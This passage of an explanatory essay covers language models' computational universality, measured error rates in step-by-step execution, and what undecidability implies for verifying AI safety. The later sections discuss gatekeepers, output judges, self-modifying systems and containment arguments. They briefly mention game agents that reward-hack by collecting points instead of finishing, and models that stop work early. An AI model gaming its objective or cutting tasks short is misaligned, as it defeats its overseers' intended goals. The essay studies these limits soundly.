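In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) had already reached a similar result by a different method, giving Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B a memory outside its context window. In each round, the software takes a prompt from the memory and inserts into it the symbol at the simulated head's position. The model replies with instructions to write a symbol, move the head and go to another prompt, and a simple text-matching program carries them out. The model has to handle only 29 different cases to simulate the same 15-state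 machine, and it got all of them right.

Some other models failed, and Schuurmans used only "if … then" instructions because he could not get reliable answers to "if … then … else". He and his co-authors later wrote that the text-matching program weakens the result because it does part of the computation. For instance, ordinary Python code keeps track of the head's position, a number that can grow without limit.

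### Limits that a longer window does not remove

If we side with Akhlaghpour, the window can be as long as the text. Qiao and colleagues asked what a single transformer with fixed weights could then do if it wrote a chain of thought before answering.

Qiao and colleagues first prove that no transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic at every length. Their proof covers any task that contains a series like 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, where each sum repeats "+ 1" once more than the last and all the answers differ. No transformer with fixed precision can handle every case of such a task. They attribute this limit to rounding. In a long enough text, the numbers that encode token positions start to repeat in a cycle, and some attention weights become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

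Exact arithmetic would remove the rounding errors, but softmax attention would still give every token some weight. In a fixed transformer the attention scores cannot exceed a certain size, so the largest share of the weight any token can get shrinks in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose that two texts of n tokens differ in one token, which is not the last. Qiao and colleagues prove that the transformer's final outputs for them differ by at most

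C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where L is the number of layers and C depends only on the transformer. With three layers, the part after C is about 0.048 for a thousand tokens and 0.00019 for a million. But changing one digit of a long sum changes the answer, however long the sum is.

The conclusion depends on how the software chooses tokens. If the right token must always score higher than the others by some fixed margin, no fixed transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it computes with exact numbers. The margin matters in practice because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so they will often not pick a token that scores only slightly higher than the others.

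If the software always takes the token with the highest score, the correct token only needs to score higher than the others, by any margin, so this argument no longer rules out success. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. They assume that the model works through each calculation by one fixed procedure and that the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution, so any exact set of weights has probability zero. Their more general theorem allows several chains of thought for each input, but fewer than roughly √n when the input has n tokens.

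They call these conditions reasonable, but the limit on chains of thought is stricter than it looks, because a model writing freely can word the same calculation in very many ways. Suitable weights can also exist even if they have probability zero. The softmax construction of Jiang and colleagues avoids the bound because its scaled attention scores can grow without limit.

### Agents

Qiao and colleagues also prove a positive result about agents. Their agent has a memory, which at first holds the input, and two transformers with fixed precision. In each round, one transformer decides whether to stop. If not, the other carries out the next step of a Turing machine, and a simple tool writes the result into the memory. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same answer on every input for which the machine halts.

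The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and each takes time proportional to the length of the text it handles. The transformers depend on the machine, and their width grows with the machine's number of states and symbols, but not with the length of the input. For a universal machine, the theorem gives one fixed agent that can run any program. A single transformer can also do both jobs if a prompt indicates which one to do.

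### Finite computers and finite windows

Defenders of Turing-completeness often reply that every real computer is finite too, and that we still call a laptop universal because its owner can add memory. Moreover, a context window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, far more than any model could go through.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a language model as a finite-state machine. It does not answer the objection about summaries, because a summary is much smaller than the window and real tasks often depend on more than two kilobytes of detail. The comparison with a laptop also supports Cui and colleagues. Nobody calls a processor universal without memory and a way to fetch data from it, and the context manager provides both for a language model.

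Many current models can also run code. Cui and colleagues accept that if the context manager can execute Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of which transformer it contains. For users, that settles what the product can compute in principle, but it is not evidence about the model, because Python would be just as powerful without it.

The strongest reply comes from Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They repeated the queue experiment on a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. An automated search found a prompt that led the model to apply all 1,857 rules of a smaller rule set correctly. They then tried untrained networks, keeping the random weights fixed and training only a code that translates the rules' symbols into inputs and the outputs back into symbols. Above a certain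 size, these networks also applied every rule correctly, whether they were recurrent networks or transformers.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can then direct it in ordinary language, but does not give the model its computational power. When a model fails at reasoning or planning, they think the prompt is at fault, not any inherent limit on what the model can compute.

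They are right that universality is different from ease of programming. But if random networks pass the test, passing it reveals very little about a particular model. Their conclusion about failures also assumes a queue that can grow without limit and software that keeps feeding it to the model. A chatbot that answers within a fixed window has neither, so a suitable prompt may not exist for it.

### Where the two sides differ

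The two sides mostly accept each other's theorems. Schuurmans himself wrote in 2023 that a deterministic model with a bounded window and nothing else is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and Cui and colleagues cite his systems as examples of full Turing power. They disagree largely over whether lengthening the window gives the same machine more tape or creates a new machine. Calling it the same machine seems more natural if the weights stay the same. But when a product's maker has set the window length, treating each length as a separate machine better describes what users have.

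It is also a mathematical question, not one of wording, whether one transformer of the standard design, with ordinary softmax attention and a single set of weights, could simulate every Turing machine if its window had no limit. Qiao and colleagues' theorems leave this open when the arithmetic is exact and the theorems' extra conditions do not hold, and the researchers list it as an unsolved problem.

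## How reliably language models carry out computations

The Turing-completeness proofs describe networks that never make a mistake, and the definition of an effective method assumes the same of the worker. Trained language models do make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often by giving them the rules of a simple machine and having them carry out its steps.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n steps in a row right is pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. One error usually spoils a long calculation, because every later step builds on it.

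| Error rate | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.997% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A computation of a million steps therefore has only a 37 percent chance of success at an error rate of one in a million per step, and a 90 percent chance at about one in ten million. The formula holds only if errors go uncorrected, and it also fails when a model tends to go wrong at the same point in every attempt.

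### Random Turing machines

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, had language models act as the universal machine. Their prompt presented the simulated tape in the form of Turing's snapshots and divided each move into seven operations: find the state, find the symbol to its right, find the symbol to its left, look up the rule, write out the piece of tape to replace, write out its replacement, and make the substitution. The model explained each operation as it went and then displayed the new tape. Software checked the tape, requested the next move if the tape was correct, and ended the run at the first error.

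The researchers generated 116 random machines with two, four or eight states, which halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 moves. Each of four models ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation so far in its context window and once with only the instructions and the current tape.

| Model | Cost with full history | Cost without history | Finished any 128-move machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $198.67 | $71.14 | yes, with full history |
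| GPT-5.2 | $41.09 | $6.21 | yes, with full history |
| GPT-5.4 | $33.59 | $11.66 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.11 | $5.34 | no |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, although it was the oldest of the four. The researchers changed almost no settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasons by default. Costs were low partly because some runs failed early and so used few tokens. All 116 machines together make only 5,568 moves, which an ordinary program would carry out in well under a second.

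Accuracy fell sharply after 20 moves for every model, and Gemini's was below 25 percent from 60 moves on. The figure for move 60 is the share of runs still free of errors at that point, among machines that run that long. Lima and colleagues misdescribe it as getting a move right about a quarter of the time. If errors were equally likely at every move, 25 percent after 60 moves would mean an accuracy of about 97.7 percent per move.

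The models did better with the full history, even though a Turing machine's next move depends only on its current snapshot. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations help the model with the present move, as worked examples would.

### Tag systems

A tag system is a simpler device than a Turing machine but just as powerful. It keeps its symbols in a queue. At each step it reads the first symbol, appends the string its rules give for that symbol, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. For example, one system deletes two symbols at a time and has the rules B → D, C → EEEDD and E → D, among others. Starting from BAEEC, it reads B, appends D and deletes BA, which leaves EECD. The next two steps give CDD and then DEEEDD.

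*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark TMBench, which had models write out up to 30 steps of each of 100 random tag systems of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94 systems entirely right, Grok 3 got 86, DeepSeek-V3 82, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69 and GPT-4.1 26. Gemini's score corresponds to about one error in 500 steps, roughly a tenth of its error rate on Lima's Turing machines. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is loose. Tag systems may also be easier for language models than Turing machines, since each step only removes symbols from the front of a queue and adds symbols to the end.

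Wu and colleagues ran Gemini for up to 1,000 steps on ten systems, and it made its first error between step 16 and step 683. They conclude that failure is inevitable because the model generates text statistically. But any device with a fixed error rate and no way to correct errors will eventually fail, so these errors show a limit on the model's reliability, not on what it could compute.

They also found that scores on TMBench had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on mathematics and science tests across twelve models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not among the twelve, scored 87 percent on a well-known mathematics competition but got only 7 of the 100 tag systems right.

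### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and over a million for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions, but their success rates fell to nearly zero at about eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

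*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the tests. A move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the solution for 13 disks. Some models also stopped early, saying they did not want to make the answer too long. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

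The objection about River Crossing is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated that test with solvable versions only, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

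Length limits do not explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by asking for the moves in small batches, Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end.

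An error rate of 2 or 3 percent per move would produce a first error at roughly move 40. That also explains why supplying the method made no difference, since the models probably knew it already and made mistakes carrying it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and describes models that write a correct algorithm in Python and then fail to follow it, usually by losing track of a variable's value. On this reading, the Apple results are good evidence of unreliable execution but weak evidence about reasoning in general.

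### Moving the bookkeeping out of the model

Qiao and colleagues tested their theory about agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one setup, a model worked out the whole expression in a single answer. In the other, it chose one operation and computed it in a separate call, and software put the result back into the expression. For example, the stored expression 15/5 + 19/3 becomes 3 + 19/3 and then 28/3.

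With 30 operators, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models working alone. On short expressions they were sometimes no better, or even worse, because each extra call is another chance for error. One of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, made 341 mathematical errors alone and 126 as an agent, but its badly formatted or unfinished answers rose from 11 to 90. The test used two small models and one of moderate size, and limited single answers to 1,024 tokens. That limit doesn't seem to have caused most of GLM's failures, because few of its answers were unfinished.

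Keeping track of intermediate results can be harder than the arithmetic itself. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short string of digits and letters. Exact tools did the calculations, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On the main provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer and 21 of those (62 percent) were right, whereas 99 percent accuracy per step would predict 14 percent. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Some were abandoned development runs, but many had stopped early or got stuck in loops, so the model's real reliability was lower than the 62 percent that Pai and Xian report.

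The model needed its earlier reasoning in its input at each turn. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, and none succeeded. Independent random errors would not produce this pattern, so repeating the attempt may not fix the problem.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new arrangement. The replies serve the same purpose as the notes Turing's clerk leaves after every step.

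Software requested several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the worst case for voting, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model errs once in 1,000 moves, requiring a lead of two votes reduces errors to about one in a million decisions, and the chance of finishing all 20 disks is about 35 percent. A lead of three reduces errors to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

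The formula assumes that errors in different answers are independent, which was not quite true. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about one time in ten. This reduced the number of moves on which several answers were wrong together.

The result shows that language models' errors need not ruin a long calculation. Meyerson and colleagues point out that they tested only execution, since they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Ordinary software also stored the arrangement of the disks and counted the votes. The same method would be harder to apply where the steps are not known in advance, or where two correct answers may look different.

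### Running an algorithm and writing a program

A language model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program of a few lines instead of listing every move. To move n disks to the third peg, the program moves the top n − 1 to the second, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The same program works for three disks or thirty.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, and a model executing the algorithm itself could make a mistake at any move. If it writes a program instead, it only has to get a short text right, and a processor then carries out the steps with hardly any risk of error. People can also test the program on a small case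 first.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are common in training data, so producing one shows little about a model's reasoning. They compare it to a student using software in an exam on integration. That is a fair reason to exclude programs from a test of execution, but not when the goal is to solve the puzzle. Programs help less when every step takes judgement, as in reading thousands of letters and keeping a running account of what they say. The model then has to carry out the steps itself, and errors accumulate unless something checks them.

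The newest model in any of these tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dates from April 2026, so the error rates may not hold for the strongest models at the end of the year. A model does not have to avoid mistakes to produce results like those that AI reached or helped reach in autumn 2026, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A search for a proof can fail any number of times as long as one attempt succeeds, and proof-checking software can reject the bad attempts, whereas Lima's test ends at the first mistake.

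Simulating a machine by hand is a poor measure of mathematical ability in people too. Turing's published table for the universal machine contained errors, so it would have scored zero on Lima's test.

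## What undecidability says about checking AI systems

Tests like Lima's only measure how often a model goes wrong on the cases tried. Showing that a system will never do a certain thing requires a proof. Some researchers argue from the theorems of Turing and Rice that nobody can have such a proof for an advanced AI system, and therefore that nobody can verify that it is safe.

### From halting to harm

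*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known version of the argument. Suppose a checker could always report correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then, if T halts, runs a procedure that harms people. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

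To extend undecidability from programs in general to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the best human minds, must be able to run any program that a universal machine can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking it would then mean checking every program, which no algorithm can do. By the Church-Turing thesis, human inspectors who only follow fixed rules could not do it either.

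Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. One rule is that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. If a program breaks this rule, running it for long enough proves that it does. But Pérez-Acle shows that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program, because it would then also confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts, which is impossible.

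Other rules are harder to check. Suppose that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If the two reports agree so far, they may still differ later, so the gatekeeper cannot rule out a leak. If one report stops short of the other, the program may only be slow, so the gatekeeper cannot always confirm a leak either.

### One program at a time

Undecidability does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

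Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

Even if a system can carry out any computation, we can still rule out some kinds of behavior. Turing's universal machine, for example, will never do anything except print, erase and move along a tape, because its rule table allows nothing else. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof when they treat running an arbitrary program T as harmless. Whether a system will cause harm becomes undecidable only when the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger a harmful act. Cutting a system off from all such acts would make it easier to check, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would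 also give up most of its benefits.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that sufficiently expressive AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability alone does not imply this. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as CSER remarks, and we don't call people unpredictable for that reason. CSER grants that complex software may still be very hard to predict in practice.

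Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with about 40 five-state Turing machines. In 2021, nobody had proved whether these machines ever halt. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled every case, though only by treating some machines individually.

Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody can yet prove that the program will never open the safe, but a gatekeeper can refuse to run it.

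### Finite inputs and time limits

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the undecidability result but propose building only systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work for each input. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and test every output, so whether every output passes is decidable. They concede that this exhaustive check is intractable.

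Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That is true if its inputs have a limited length, but not in general. For example, a program could take an input n, run some other program for n steps, open the safe if that program has halted by then, and otherwise stop. It always halts, but it keeps the safe closed on every input only if the other program runs forever.

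A time limit also makes checking decidable, but the check may still take a long time. Suppose the gatekeeper only needs to know whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Running the program for T steps answers the question, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better on every program. For any checker, someone can write a program that, like Contrary in the proof about halting, runs the checker on its own text, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the T steps, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for at least a fixed fraction of T steps on this program.

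The same reasoning applies to finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it never will. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. For some programs, an always-correct checker needs roughly that many steps.

Such programs are rare among those not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones, apart from a few programs whose status his methods could not settle. This result gives little assurance about programs written to get past the checker.

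### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that one fixed, finite system is decidable. But he argues, against Melo and colleagues, that an AI system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order formula is true over all finite collections of objects.

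Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all cases at once and leaves particular cases open. Mathematicians often prove that particular statements hold for every finite collection.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for a wide range of rules by which a system might modify itself, no algorithm can determine for every safe version whether the next version will be safe. He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. That does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every question with a digit from 1 to 9, and each modification adds 2 to all its answers and keeps only the last digit. An answer of 8 then becomes 0, which is unsafe. No algorithm can tell for every safe program whether it ever answers 8, so his theorem applies. But a program that always answers 1 will change to answering 3, then 5, 7, 9 and 1 again, so we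 can prove that it will always be safe even though it never stops changing.

His theorem does give a reason not to let a system modify itself without restriction and expect a general method to predict the results. The designer can instead limit the kinds of modification allowed, or make the system stop after each one until a checker approves it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both options and notes that the first reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement and the second takes time.

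### Verifying neural networks

A common question in verification is whether any input makes a network give a forbidden output. Researchers have worked out how hard this question is to answer for several kinds of transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) covers transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers a simplified kind in which each position attends to exactly one other.

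| Source | Transformer | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | idealised, with numbers of unlimited precision | any length | undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | the same | up to n tokens | decidable, and as hard as 3-SAT |
| Sälzer and colleagues | numbers with a fixed number of bits | any length | decidable, but at least as hard as any problem whose solutions take exponential time to check |
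| Bergsträßer and colleagues | one-position attention | any length | decidable, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network |

The last result holds because a small transformer can reject everything except extremely long texts. For example, it can accept only a text that lists the four-digit binary numbers in order from 0000 to 1111. It uses attention to compare each number with the one before. With N digits, the list has 2ᴺ entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend the idea so that the shortest text the network accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols, while the network's size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Anyone who tested only shorter texts would conclude that the network never accepts.

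Such texts don't fit in a real context window, so the problem belongs in the table's second row. Like 3-SAT, it may be easy in many practical cases, but no known method is fast in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that verification tools have made substantial progress on simpler feed-forward networks, but that transformers remain "largely out of reach".

Undecidability has not prevented progress on small examples. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) worked with C-RASP, a simple programming language that describes what transformers can do by counting earlier symbols. For instance, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets match by counting the opening and closing ones. No algorithm can decide in general whether a C-RASP program accepts any text. The researchers' tool translates each program into a language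 for embedded control systems that has good verification software. The tool took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark, including the time to learn a program from examples. The benchmark programs have only a handful of rules, and a proof about one of them applies to a trained network only if the two behave alike.

### Checkers that may refuse

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program, and complete if it approves every safe one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast for every system. This is the practical limit that remains after the objections above, and engineers usually deal with it by giving up completeness. The eBPF verifier in Linux, for example, examines small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's core, and rejects any that it cannot prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the programmer must supply a proof that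 the program is safe, and the checker only has to verify that proof.

Every sound checker fails to approve some safe programs. For any given checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for the checker's certificate of the program's own safety and opens a safe, which is forbidden, if it finds one. A sound checker never issues that certificate, because it would be false. The program therefore never opens the safe, so it is safe but unapproved. In his tests, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

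Rejecting that program does no harm, but a crude checker also rejects useful ones. The simplest sound rule approves a program only if it contains no instruction to open the safe. Pérez-Acle applied this rule to every machine of a simple finite kind. It approved 72 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47 percent of those with five.

Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricted classes of programs are no use for a superintelligence, because we would want its help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. But Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper does not have to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one. If a safe program is too obscure to check, its author can often write a more transparent one that does the same job. Nobody has shown how well this would work for the most ambitious tasks, but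 the halting problem does not settle that question.

A supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than whatever found them. For example, the software that checked the proof about five-state machines could not have devised it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor. This is true only if the supervisor has to predict everything the system might do.

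Melo and colleagues suggest a way to use a network without verifying it. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Whatever the network does, every output that gets through is then either one the judge accepted or the default, provided that the network always produces an output. An agent runs a model in a loop, so the loop also needs a step limit, and the judge has to check the whole course of action as well as single answers.

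### What counts as harm

Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. The proofs avoid this difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the programming language includes an explicit operation that harms people, and Pérez-Acle calls his forbidden operation "a specified event, not a model of harm".

Whether an output is harmful can depend on the setting, since the same chemical instructions may help a farmer or a poisoner. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, so it applies directly to harm only after someone has specified which outputs are harmful in which circumstances.

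A precise definition can also describe the wrong goal. Melo and colleagues mention game-playing agents that learn to collect points through unintended behaviour instead of finishing the game. A proof that such an agent maximises its score would not show that it pursues the intended goal. Current filters for language models often use another trained model as the judge. This avoids writing a definition but gives up the guarantee of a proof, because the judge can make mistakes too.

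Some rules, such as a ban on deleting files or a limit on spending, are easier to state exactly. Engineers can enforce these by checking each action before the system carries it out, without proving a theorem about everything the system might compute.
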